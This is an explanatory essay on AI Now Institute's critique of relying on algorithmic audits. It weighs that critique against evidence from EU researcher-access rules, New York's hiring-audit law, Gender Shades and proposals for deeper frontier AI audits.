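# AI Now Institute's case against relying on audits for algorithmic accountability

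## What AI Now published in 2023 and what it meant by an audit

In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in the United States, argued that governments should not make audits, or rules opening up company data, their "primary policy response to harmful AI". An algorithmic audit examines an automated system, or the organisation running it, against some measure of performance, fairness, safety or legal compliance. Employers use automated systems to screen job applicants, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and social networks use them to choose what people see. By 2023 many legislators and researchers saw auditing as the obvious way to find out whether such systems were doing harm. AI Now wanted governments to lead with firmer measures: bans, moratoria, and rules requiring companies to show that their products are fit for release.

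*AI Now 2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and Myers West, 2023), a report of roughly a hundred pages, makes the case against relying on audits in one chapter. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West are now joint executive directors of the AI Now Institute, which has studied the social consequences of AI since 2017. The institute says it has operated independently since mid-2022, is funded by foundation grants and accepts no money from corporate donors.

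Both authors had just left government. In November 2021 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), appointed them as senior advisers on AI. The FTC enforces US consumer-protection and competition law. Meredith Whittaker, then AI Now's faculty director, joined the agency with them. ChatGPT came out during their last month there. Both authors write that the experience helped set their agenda, and much of the report deals with mergers and market power, which the FTC handles routinely.

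Kak and Myers West treat concentrated power as the core problem of AI. They argue that a handful of companies, chiefly Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, hold the behavioural data that consumer AI products need and own the computing infrastructure that smaller AI firms have to rent. They add that governments have begun to treat these companies as strategic assets in a contest with China, which they should support and never restrain. On this view, a proposed law should be judged by whether it makes the companies less powerful. They think audits do badly by that standard because audits "fail to confront the power imbalances between Big Tech and the public" and may even strengthen the industry.

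The chapter on audits therefore supports two of the report's general priorities. Kak and Myers West want to shift the burden of proof to companies, which would have to show that their systems do no harm. At present, regulators, journalists and the public have to show that the systems are harmful. They also advise reformers to notice when an industry has adopted a policy and made it ineffective, and then to change course.

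### Audits, impact assessments and data access

AI Now drew its vocabulary from *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of the auditing field. The three researchers listed 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or related to algorithmic audits, collected 152 survey responses and interviewed ten leading figures. Whittaker, one of the ten, told them that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point". They classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the company being audited.

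A first-party audit is one that a company's own staff carry out. Amazon reviewed an experimental hiring algorithm this way, found that it discriminated against women, and abandoned it, as the press reported in 2018. Internal auditors can see everything they need and are well placed to get faults fixed, but the public seldom learns what they found. In a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, no first-party auditors reported lacking access to data or technical components, compared with 58% of contracted auditors and half of those with no tie to the company.

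In a second-party audit, the company hires a contractor to audit it. Two academics, Wilson and Mislove, did this for the candidate-screening firm pymetrics, examining its code and testing how the code performed on deliberately biased data. They published the methods and results, which is unusual. The firm then marketed the work as a "third-party audit", although it had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Members of the research community objected in an open letter.

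Third-party auditors have no contract with the company they audit. Northpointe, for example, sold software that scored defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica, a news organisation that had no contract with Northpointe, analysed the scores and showed that the software wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. AI Now calls such audits "pivotal" in rousing public advocacy against harmful AI.

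The pymetrics dispute was partly about terminology, which remains inconsistent. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on how to design a system of outside audits, uses "third-party" to include auditors selected and paid by the company they audit, and warns of the resulting conflicts of interest. *AI auditing* (2024) drops the three-way scheme and calls every auditor with a contract "internal", including the "independent auditors" that European law requires large platforms to hire. AI Now reserves "third-party" for auditors with no contract of any kind.

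AI Now used the classification but not the accompanying recommendations. Costanza-Chock and colleagues wanted the law to require owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards, and 95% of their respondents favoured some kind of audit mandate.

Kak and Myers West apply their argument to impact assessments and data-access mandates as well as audits. An impact assessment is a documented study of the harm a system could do, usually written by its developer or user. European data-protection law already requires one in some cases, and AI Now grants that these documents leave a record that regulators can use to check compliance. A data-access mandate legally requires companies to give regulators or approved researchers access to internal data. Someone must still study the data to produce any findings. One example is the Platform Accountability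 and Transparency Act, a 2022 US bill that would have given outside researchers access to platform data.

### What the instruments have in common

Kak and Myers West group audits, impact assessments and data-access mandates because they think all three share four features. One is that each responds to the "black box" problem, the worry that outsiders can't detect or diagnose a system's harms without seeing its components and logic. An audit inspects the system, an impact assessment has the company describe it, and a data-access mandate gives others some of that information.

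They also share a technical focus. Kak and Myers West argue that evaluators typically measure how a system performs and pay little attention to the setting in which people use it or the business model behind it. An auditor can establish that a screening tool passes men and women at equal rates without asking whether an employer should score applicants that way. The report quotes two critics of the field, Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who complained that this kind of work leaves no room for a more basic question: "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?"

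The survey evidence only partly supports this description. Of the 46 auditors who told Costanza-Chock and colleagues what they examine, just over three-quarters said they assessed accuracy and fairness on sample data, and about half said they looked at the corporate environment and engineering process. But 74% said they assessed real-world outcomes. That figure is self-reported, and few of the auditors would share documents that could be used to check it.

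AI Now's argument depends mostly on the fact that all three instruments are procedural. A procedural rule requires steps such as testing, documenting or disclosing, but forbids no outcome. A bright-line rule is a clear prohibition or limit that applies without case-by-case weighing. For example, an employer might use software that claims to read workers' emotions from their faces. A procedural rule might require the employer to test the software for bias, write up the results and tell staff about it, but would then let the employer keep using it. The kind of bright-line rule AI Now favours would ban its use, however well it scored. Kak and Myers West think companies can easily absorb procedure as a cost of doing business. They admit that this also makes procedural rules less controversial, and so easier to pass.

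Audits and assessments look for discrimination, manipulation of consumers, and failures of privacy or security, but they leave out competition. Kak and Myers West know of cases in which regulators acted over data to protect competition, such as the European Commission's action over Amazon's use of data from independent sellers on its marketplace. They describe these cases as cut off from the debate about algorithmic accountability. This is a large gap for them because they think market power is the root of the trouble. It also explains their interest in structural remedies, which change a company's power or business model, for example by limiting data collection or forcing a company to separate its businesses.

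### The policies AI Now was answering

Three policies from 2022 and 2023 formed the background to the chapter. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that came into force in 2022, requires audits and gives regulators and vetted researchers a way to obtain company data. In the United States, members of Congress reintroduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2022. The bill would have had the FTC require companies to assess the impact of automated systems that make important decisions. It dates from 2019, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group that supports it. The bill did not pass, and Senator Ron Wyden introduced a successor, the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, which the Senate referred to committee.

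The third was the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a set of voluntary guidelines that endorsed independent audits. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's main standards body, released it in January 2023, less than three months before AI Now's report. NIST is now revising the framework, partly because the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

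Kak and Myers West were suspicious because business welcomed these measures. They quote Jordan Crenshaw, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, who told a House hearing in September 2022: "We believe it's premature to get into prescriptive regulation." He then endorsed voluntary frameworks like NIST's. Microsoft, Google, Meta, IBM and other companies had publicised their own auditing tools or programmes, while consultancies such as Deloitte and PwC sold auditing as a service. Some companies did not sustain their internal work on accountability. Twitter dissolved its ethics and accountability team after Elon Musk bought the company, and Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team in March 2023.

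### The three claims and how far they go

Kak and Myers West open the chapter by arguing that audits, impact assessments and data access were replacing measures that would demand more fundamental change, and that the industry was encouraging this. They thought governments and campaigners were putting a disproportionate share of their limited energy into this one approach, often to the exclusion of other remedies.

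Kak and Myers West argue that auditors have no agreed standards or methods, and no consensus on what counts as a harm. They ask, "What are we auditing for?", and expect whoever conducts the audit to answer that question, which will often mean the company or a firm it pays. That auditor can limit the audit to the issues least threatening to the business. Kak and Myers West predict that audits will more likely than not decline into a "checkbox" exercise.

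Finally, AI Now argues that audits and data-access mandates leave most of the work of finding harm to researchers and to the communities that AI systems injure, who have the least money and time for it. Proposals to involve those communities more closely in audits would add to their work. This claim comes late in the chapter but early in the executive summary, where AI Now connects it to the burden of proof and compares AI with food, medicine and finance, where companies must demonstrate that they comply with the law.

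How much AI Now wanted to give up is harder to settle, because the text supports conflicting readings. In their summary, Kak and Myers West write that some "trendy policy responses" fail to address differences in power and "should be abandoned". They do not name audits there, but they give almost word for word the same reason against audits a few pages later, and it is hard to think which other policies they had in mind. They also write that the lack of standards will leave audit tools "forever" compromised, an objection that no change in the surrounding law would remove.

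Most of the detail points to a milder position. AI Now calls the push for greater visibility into these systems "valuable" and access to platform data "both needed and societally beneficial". It asks for legal protection for researchers who collect data from websites without permission. It sees more promise in governance audits, which examine how a company designs, manages and oversees a system, than in technical tests. It considers data access harmful when governments use it in place of structural remedies. AI Now states its position most plainly in the summary, where it writes that in an ideal world such measures "would live alongside clear standards of accountability and bright-line prohibitions".

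The milder reading is better supported, and it matches the wording of the formal recommendation to displace audits "as the primary policy response". On that reading, AI Now objects to the priority governments give audits, and a legislature could keep them if it also passed prohibitions. Kak and Myers West follow their remark about an ideal world with "this is not what we see happening". Much of their case therefore depends on their judgement of what legislatures were doing in early 2023, and it would weaken if legislatures later adopted audits and prohibitions together.

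## Who does the work of finding harm

Suppose a company sells hiring software that scores older applicants too low. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, and noticing the pattern requires the scores of many applicants. The vendor and the employer have those scores but little reason to look. So an academic, a journalist or a campaign group has to suspect a problem, get access to the system, design and pay for a test, and publish the results at some legal risk. The company can then fix the software, dispute the method or ignore the findings, often depending on how much bad publicity it gets, and employers keep using the software throughout.

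The AI Now Institute argues that data-access laws help outsiders with only one step of this sequence, getting access. The laws rest on the assumption that "a robust and well-resourced body of researchers" has the time and expertise to do the rest. In AI Now's view this is "far from the reality", and companies benefit from the assumption because it shifts responsibility for the safety of their products away from them. AI Now also worries that economic pressure exposes academic researchers to corporate influence.

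For similar reasons, AI Now distrusts calls for auditors to involve the people a system affects, which critics of narrow technical testing often make. It objects that this asks for more work from people the system may already have harmed, and that companies could use their involvement to appear legitimate without changing what they do. It supports research that communities conduct themselves, with proper funding and legal protection, because the company doesn't direct it. But a tenants' group with a grant to investigate screening software is still doing work that the software's maker could have done before selling it.

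### Three ways to keep researchers out

AI Now predicted that data-access laws would let platforms control who studies them. A narrow legal definition of "researcher" could exclude investigative journalists and campaigners, and a company could claim that a data request was infeasible or too burdensome. If companies could review research before publication, they could suppress critical findings as trade secrets. Companies had already obstructed researchers without using such laws. In August 2021, Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were investigating political advertising on Facebook.

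AI Now wanted a "safe harbour" giving legal immunity to researchers who act in good faith. It was especially concerned about scraping, the automated copying of material from websites, which researchers use when companies refuse to share data. In 2023 US courts were still deciding whether scraping for research could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law.

### Researcher access in Europe

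Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act has since given these predictions a practical test. It entitles researchers who study "systemic risks", such as illegal content or threats to elections, to data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. In August 2026 the European Commission extended the rules to ChatGPT by listing it as a very large search engine (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

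Researchers who want public data, such as posts that anyone can see, apply to the platform. Those who want internal data, such as records of what users have reported, apply to a national regulator. If the regulator approves them as "vetted researchers", it asks the platform for the data on their behalf. Applications for internal data opened on 28 October 2025.

Regulators had received 49 of these applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). A Commission official told Brandstätter (2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*) that no researcher had yet obtained any internal data, but thought the process was improving. In mid-September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had still not approved anyone, according to the notes in Bruns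 (2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's rejected application. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar at Dutch universities, wanted TikTok data to study how paid political content spread during Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of them had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. The team applied on the day the portal opened, and on 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator turned them down on five of seven criteria. One reason was that they had not proved they were researchers, because they sent documents in a language that was not official in Ireland.

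Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They applied before the regulators had issued guidance, and they think strict safeguards are right for data this sensitive. But the procedure takes a lot of work. They advise future applicants to recruit their university's lawyers, data-protection officer, security staff and data managers before starting, and say that researchers at different universities may need contracts that divide liability for a data breach. They describe Article 40 as a legal procedure with "an incredibly high burden of proof". That burden falls on researchers, although AI Now wanted companies to carry it.

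AI Now was right that access would be hard to get, but it misjudged who would stand in the way of access to internal data. So far the obstacle has been a public authority with a long queue. Many platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then on the list. Platforms can object later, once a regulator has requested data, by asking for changes to the request and seeking mediation, as Tech Policy Press explains. They would presumably claim infeasibility at that point, but there had been no approvals by mid-September, so there was no record of how platforms would use their chance to object.

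AI Now's other two predictions have had mixed results. Applicants for internal data must belong to a research institution, which shuts out most journalists, but applicants for public data need not, according to the European Commission (2025). The law requires vetted researchers to make their results public free of charge, which discourages secrecy, but data protection may still limit what they publish. The Irish regulator faulted Goanta and Iamnitchi for not explaining well enough how they would handle data protection, and the two researchers suspect that some findings will be too sensitive for ordinary peer review.

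Platforms control access to public data. A tracking project at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin found that X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters, according to Bruns (2026), in *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms*. These proportions are rough because researchers report their own cases to the tracker. None of the applicants it followed got direct access from X, and several faced round after round of questions, writes Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*.

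In October 2025 the European Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had breached their transparency obligations and may have made public data hard for researchers to get (DW, *TikTok, Meta in breach of transparency obligations*, 2025). In December it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures over researcher access. X then promised free access, faster decisions and an outside audit of the changes. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out, although a board of national regulators had judged the whole plan insufficient because of its audit measures (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). Even this enforcement makes work for outsiders because, as Samuel points out, researchers will have to keep submitting applications to find out whether X has really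 changed.

Researchers who do get access may receive data with large gaps. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) describe setting up accounts posing as ordinary users during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election, and recording every post that Instagram and TikTok recommended to those accounts. They then tried to retrieve the same posts through the platforms' official research tools. Instagram's tool leaves out accounts with too few followers, which alone removed 49% of the posts. On TikTok, between 18% and 23% of posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts.

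The tools also left out much of each post's data. TikTok's supplied 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sends to a browser, omitting moderation labels and markers showing that the platform had reduced a post's reach. A researcher who relied on the official tool would learn much more about users than about the platform's own decisions. Bekavac and Palmieri could detect the gaps only because they had scraped the posts themselves, which is good evidence for AI Now's safe harbour. X has agreed to state in its terms that it does not contractually prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data, but it could still block them by technical means.

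Outsiders lack more than access. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems and catalogued 435 auditing tools. Many help auditors set standards or measure how a system performs. The researchers found much less support for discovering unknown harms at the start of an audit or getting someone to act on the results at the end. In the hiring example, an auditor who had the data could find plenty of software for comparing scores by age, but little help in working out that age was the problem or in making the vendor respond.

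### When outside audits have worked

AI Now's argument has to account for a well-known successful audit, *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of members of parliament from African and European countries. All three services made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

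Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on updated versions of the three products and added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
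| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies that Buolamwini and Gebru had publicly named all released new versions within seven months, and their error rates fell a great deal. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, had error rates close to those the other three had started with. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that publicity worked. Nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's products earlier, so they may also have been improving, and the named companies knew what sort of photographs the auditors would use. The figures are now too old to be a guide to current face analysis.

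*Gender Shades* shows that a few outsiders with little money can change what large companies sell. The companies sold these services openly, so anyone could submit photographs and check the answers, an advantage that researchers studying TikTok lack. The results also support AI Now in one respect, because Amazon and Kairos still had high error rates when outsiders tested them, even though they could have run the same test themselves after reading about their competitors' failures. If companies wait to be named before testing their own products, outsiders have to repeat the work for every product.

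The burden claim is much weaker against audits that companies must commission and pay for, which the Digital Services Act also requires. Each year the largest platforms assess the risks they pose and publish the results, along with reports from outside auditors. Scott and Jahangir (2026) review the latest batch in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. The usual complaint about such audits is that the company also picks the auditor, which calls the auditor's independence into question but has little to do with unpaid labour.

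Outsiders still have to read the resulting reports, which Scott and Jahangir call "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". They built a tool that lets AI assistants search the reports and point to the relevant pages. Tools like this could make outside scrutiny much easier when the documents are public, but they can't supply data that a company has withheld.

### Should outsiders do less, or get more help?

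Many researchers draw the opposite lesson from these difficulties. They argue that because outsiders find harms that companies miss or hide, governments should give them the access and money they need to find more. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues make this case by comparing AI with other fields that rely on audits, such as finance and environmental protection. They agree with AI Now that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable. They blame poor institutional design and want laws that give outside auditors a secure role, with access to systems and protection from retaliation.

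*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) argues that someone independent has to establish whether restrictions on platforms work, which applies even to the firm rules AI Now prefers. In August 2026, for example, Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers. The data needed to check whether such measures work has become harder to get. X withdrew its free research access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for tracking posts, in 2024. Boutopoulou works for a publicly funded taskforce on data access, so she has a professional interest in this conclusion, but it holds for almost any restriction on what a platform may do.

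AI Now would accept most of this, since it has asked for such help itself. The remaining disagreement is about what happens if outsiders find nothing or never get access. An access law leaves the product on the market while they try, whereas AI Now wants it kept off until the company has produced its own evidence.

### Making companies prove their case first

AI Now took the regulation of finance, food and medicine as its model for shifting the burden of proof. It developed the idea in August 2023 with EPIC and the campaign group Accountable Tech. Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) sets out three principles and a set of proposals for US policymakers. Its title reflects the three groups' view that nobody should take AI companies' good intentions on trust.

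The first is to enforce existing laws at once. Discrimination in hiring or lending is illegal whether or not software is involved. The FTC can already pursue false claims about AI products, and it has forced companies to delete algorithms trained on improperly obtained data. The three groups suspected that industry leaders were praising slow proposals, such as a new agency, to delay enforcement of existing laws.

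The second principle is to use bright-line rules that are easy to administer, including bans on some uses of AI and limits on data collection. The groups reject "complex frameworks that rely primarily on auditing", particularly when companies audit themselves or hire the auditor. They argue that these frameworks strengthen the biggest companies and overburden small ones.

The third principle puts the burden of proof on companies at every stage of a system's life. Accountable Tech and its partners used drug approval as their main example. A drug company tests a compound on animals, applies for permission to test it on people, runs three phases of clinical trials, and then submits the evidence to a regulator, which decides whether the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. About one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval. The groups thought AI rules would have to be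 faster and more flexible than those for drugs, and they did not insist on a drug-style agency for AI.

A company would have to document, while developing a system, how it looked for foreseeable harms and what it proposed to do about them. Before release, it would have to show that the system worked as advertised and complied with the law. The system would also have to meet five standards from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*: safety and effectiveness, protection from discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Regulators could demand more tests or changes before approving the system, and a public version of the documentation would go into a federal database.

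After release, the company would still have to monitor risks, report serious ones quickly, handle complaints and tell people when they were dealing with AI. Every year it would assess the system's effects on civil rights and privacy, and independent auditors with full access to the data would check the assessments. AI Now therefore kept audits and impact assessments in its scheme, four months after arguing against relying on them. The audits and assessments would follow a decision to approve the system and would no longer be the main safeguard.

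In the hiring example, the vendor would have to compare scores by age before selling the software, and a regulator could refuse approval if the vendor had not done so. The comparison would not depend on a rejected applicant suspecting anything.

### Checking the company's evidence

The main difficulty is that someone must still check what the company submits. A vendor could test its software on an unrepresentative group of applicants, or leave out a test that went badly. Drug regulators employ teams of reviewers to catch such problems. The Zero Trust proposals describe US enforcement agencies as "under-resourced", yet the proposals would depend on regulators to judge evidence about a wide range of products. Reversing the burden of proof would make companies pay to produce the evidence, but the public would still pay for much of the checking.

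Regulators can compel companies to answer, which gives them a large advantage over outside researchers. In October 2026 TikTok, X and Meta lost a High Court challenge to demands from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, for extensive data on how they moderate harmful content. It was the first legal test of Ofcom's new power to request such data, as Hudson (2026) reports in *Social media giants must provide 'vast' amounts of data to Ofcom*. A university team seeking the same data would have had to rely on a regulator to demand it.

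AI is also harder to approve than a drug in some ways. A drug company seeks approval for a particular use, and a trial can measure how well the drug works for that use. The comparison helps with hiring software, but not with a general-purpose language model, which people use for purposes its developer never tested. The three groups acknowledge that such a model would need different tests from a hiring tool, but they do not specify how much evidence would be enough. A strict standard could keep useful products off the market for years, and the cost of meeting it would fall hardest on small companies, the same fault the groups find in audit schemes.

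These problems do not defeat the proposal, because its main benefit is to give companies a reason to look for harm. When nobody knew whether a system was harmful, the company would lose sales until it supplied the missing evidence. That would be a gain even if regulators sometimes approved the wrong products. Outside researchers would still be needed, because a regulator that relied entirely on companies' own evidence could easily miss gaps like those that Bekavac and Palmieri found in Instagram's data.

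## Who decides what an audit measures

A company can't prove that its product is acceptable without a definition of acceptable. If the law doesn't provide one, the company or the auditor it hires has to choose, and the AI Now Institute expects them to choose the least threatening definition, which in practice means whatever is easy to measure and cheap to fix. For example, if hiring software scores men and women differently, the vendor can adjust the model far more easily than it can redesign or withdraw the product.

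By 2023, companies were already designing the tools for assessing AI. IBM offered a toolkit for measuring fairness, Microsoft published a template for impact assessments, and Salesforce produced a model for judging how mature a company's AI ethics were. When the Digital Services Act introduced compulsory audits without "specific parameters and audit methodology", Deloitte proposed using its own methods.

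AI Now also cites Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms and said in 2021 that she would never audit Facebook. She thought the harms were too diffuse and varied for any template. What counts as harmful on a social network, and who is competent to judge it, differs between countries and groups within them. Her refusal is harder for reformers to answer than Deloitte's offer, because legislators could deal with Deloitte by prescribing a method, but O'Neil doubted that any one method would fit.

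Goodman and Tréhu (2022), in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, describe how, when nobody has settled the standard, an inadequate audit can be used to give false assurance that a company complies with laws or norms. They call this "audit-washing." One of their examples is the privacy assessments that the FTC requires after some settlements. In these assessments, an outside assessor compares a company's practices with the company's own goals. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which it lost several court rulings, some of which suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law.

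Goodman and Tréhu's other main example is the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018 under pressure from Congress and campaigners. The auditors were good, and their 89-page final report called the company's decision to leave up certain posts by Donald Trump a significant setback for civil rights. But the audit had no benchmark that Facebook could fail, and nobody could compel the company to act on the findings. Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, said Facebook would not make every change the auditors wanted. Goodman and Tréhu still favour auditing, provided that the rules specify who conducts an audit, what it covers, why it is done, and by what standard.

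### What a bias test leaves out

Testing for bias is the most developed kind of algorithmic audit, and AI Now considers it the most obviously deficient. The tests resemble laboratory experiments and leave out the managers who will defer to a score or use it to avoid blame. The data often come from institutions that have discriminated in the past, so collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. Choosing a measure of fairness involves value judgements that aren't visible in the resulting number. The tests also sort people into fixed groups, as if racial categories were facts of nature.

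New York City's hiring-audit law, Local Law 144, illustrates these objections. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The main statistic is the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) defines as a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

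Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the software selects 100 of the men and 60 of the women:

- Selection rate for men: 100 ÷ 400 = 25%
- Selection rate for women: 60 ÷ 400 = 15%
- Impact ratio for women: 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60

Women got through 60% as often as men. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish the 0.60 and keep using the software without breaking the city's law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

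The ratio does not explain the gap. If 200 of the men and 120 of the women were qualified, and the software picked half of each qualified group and nobody else, qualified men and women would have the same chance, but the impact ratio would still be 0.60. Whether that is fair depends on which comparison matters more, and on whether the employer's idea of "qualified" is biased. The employer could also raise the ratio to 0.80 without helping any women, by having the software select only 75 men, which would lower the men's rate to 18.75%.

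Some tools give applicants a score without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median. This figure is of little use if the employer interviews only the top 5%, because women could be common in the upper half but almost absent from that 5%.

The law covers only sex, race and ethnicity, separately and in combination. Software that scored older applicants too low could therefore produce a perfect set of ratios. The required figures also don't show whether a high score predicts good work.

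### What happened in New York

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators posed as job seekers in the law's first months and searched for the documents that 391 employers should have published if the law applied to them. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices telling applicants about the software from 13. Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them.

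Employers' discretion comes from the definition of a covered tool. Software is covered only if its output is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. Two employers could use the same software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their internal procedures. Applicants cannot check those descriptions.

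Employers also have reason to avoid finding out how their software performs. Publishing a low impact ratio could invite a discrimination suit costing far more than the city's fines, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. This makes the published results hard to interpret. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the researchers collected, 96% were above 0.8, but employers with lower ratios may have kept them private or decided that the law did not apply.

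Gerchick and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central archive and some employers replaced old audits with new ones. Many results were incomplete. Some auditors used test data instead of records of real applicants, and some combined data in ways the researchers could not separate. An audit that pools data from many employers can hide one employer's very poor ratio.

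Missing demographic data can change an audit's result. Suppose that 100 of 400 men and 84 of 400 women get through, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.84. Another 100 applicants do not state their sex, and ten of them get through. If all 100 are women, the women's rate is 94 out of 500, or 18.8%, and the ratio drops to 0.75, below the four-fifths line. That is an extreme assumption, but Gerchick and colleagues found that, once they allowed for missing data, tools could often fall below that line.

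In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the law's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies and flagged one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same group, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints. The department had particular trouble with employers that disclosed nothing, according to a summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). It has promised to look for violations more actively.

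Weak enforcement is not much of an argument against audits, because an unenforced ban would fail too. The metric would still be a problem if every covered employer published on time. Applicants would have many more impact ratios, but the ratios would have the same gaps, and no employer would have to change its software because of them.

AI Now's claim best fits the rule on scope, which in effect lets the employer decide whether an audit takes place. It fits the metric less well. The city chose the impact ratio, so companies could not substitute a more flattering statistic, yet the audits were still weak. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors still had considerable freedom in how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. But even a perfectly specified measurement would have had limited effect, because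 employers did not have to reach any particular result.

### Europe's broader audits

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest platforms. It goes further than New York's law by requiring the auditor to give an opinion on whether the company complied with the Act. The opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The company still picks and pays the auditor, but the Act bars fees that depend on the result and restricts the other services the auditor can sell the company.

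Some of the duties, such as keeping a searchable public archive of advertisements, are easy to check, but others require a great deal of judgement. For example, platforms must respond to systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. Two honest auditors could examine the same measures to protect teenagers and disagree about whether they were reasonable. One might accept evidence that the platform had followed a sensible process, while the other might want proof that teenagers had come to less harm. A positive audit opinion on this duty might therefore mean something quite different for one platform than for another.

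The European Commission added detailed audit rules in October 2023, six months after AI Now criticised this breadth. The rules standardise much of the procedure but do not define how much risk to teenagers, elections or free expression is acceptable.

### The case for deeper audits

The best reply to AI Now concedes that most existing audits are too shallow. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose much more demanding audits of companies that develop "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable ones. They call their auditors "third-party", but the audited company could be paying them, and AI Now would then class the work as a second-party audit.

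They define four levels of assurance, each giving the auditor more access and requiring less trust in the company:

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and some internal information | Obvious dangerous abilities and glaring gaps in safeguards | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; deeper system access, internal records and staff interviews | Negligence and selective reporting of test results | $1 million or more |
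| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and decisions | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception by a company with ample resources | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that auditors could already work at the first level and might reach the second by mid-year, but that the top two were not yet feasible.

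Their auditors would choose their own metrics and could widen an investigation as problems emerged. They would also examine the whole company, because a favourable audit of a public chatbot can mislead if the company is running a riskier model internally. This answers much of AI Now's complaint about narrow technical tests that companies can influence.

The independence rules are also strict. Lead auditors could not hold a direct stake in the company, audit firms could not rely heavily on one client, and staff would have to wait before moving between auditor and developer. Fees could not depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues admit that this is not enough, since an auditor may still hope for repeat business. They point to the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard. At the third level, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They want progress towards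 this by the end of 2026.

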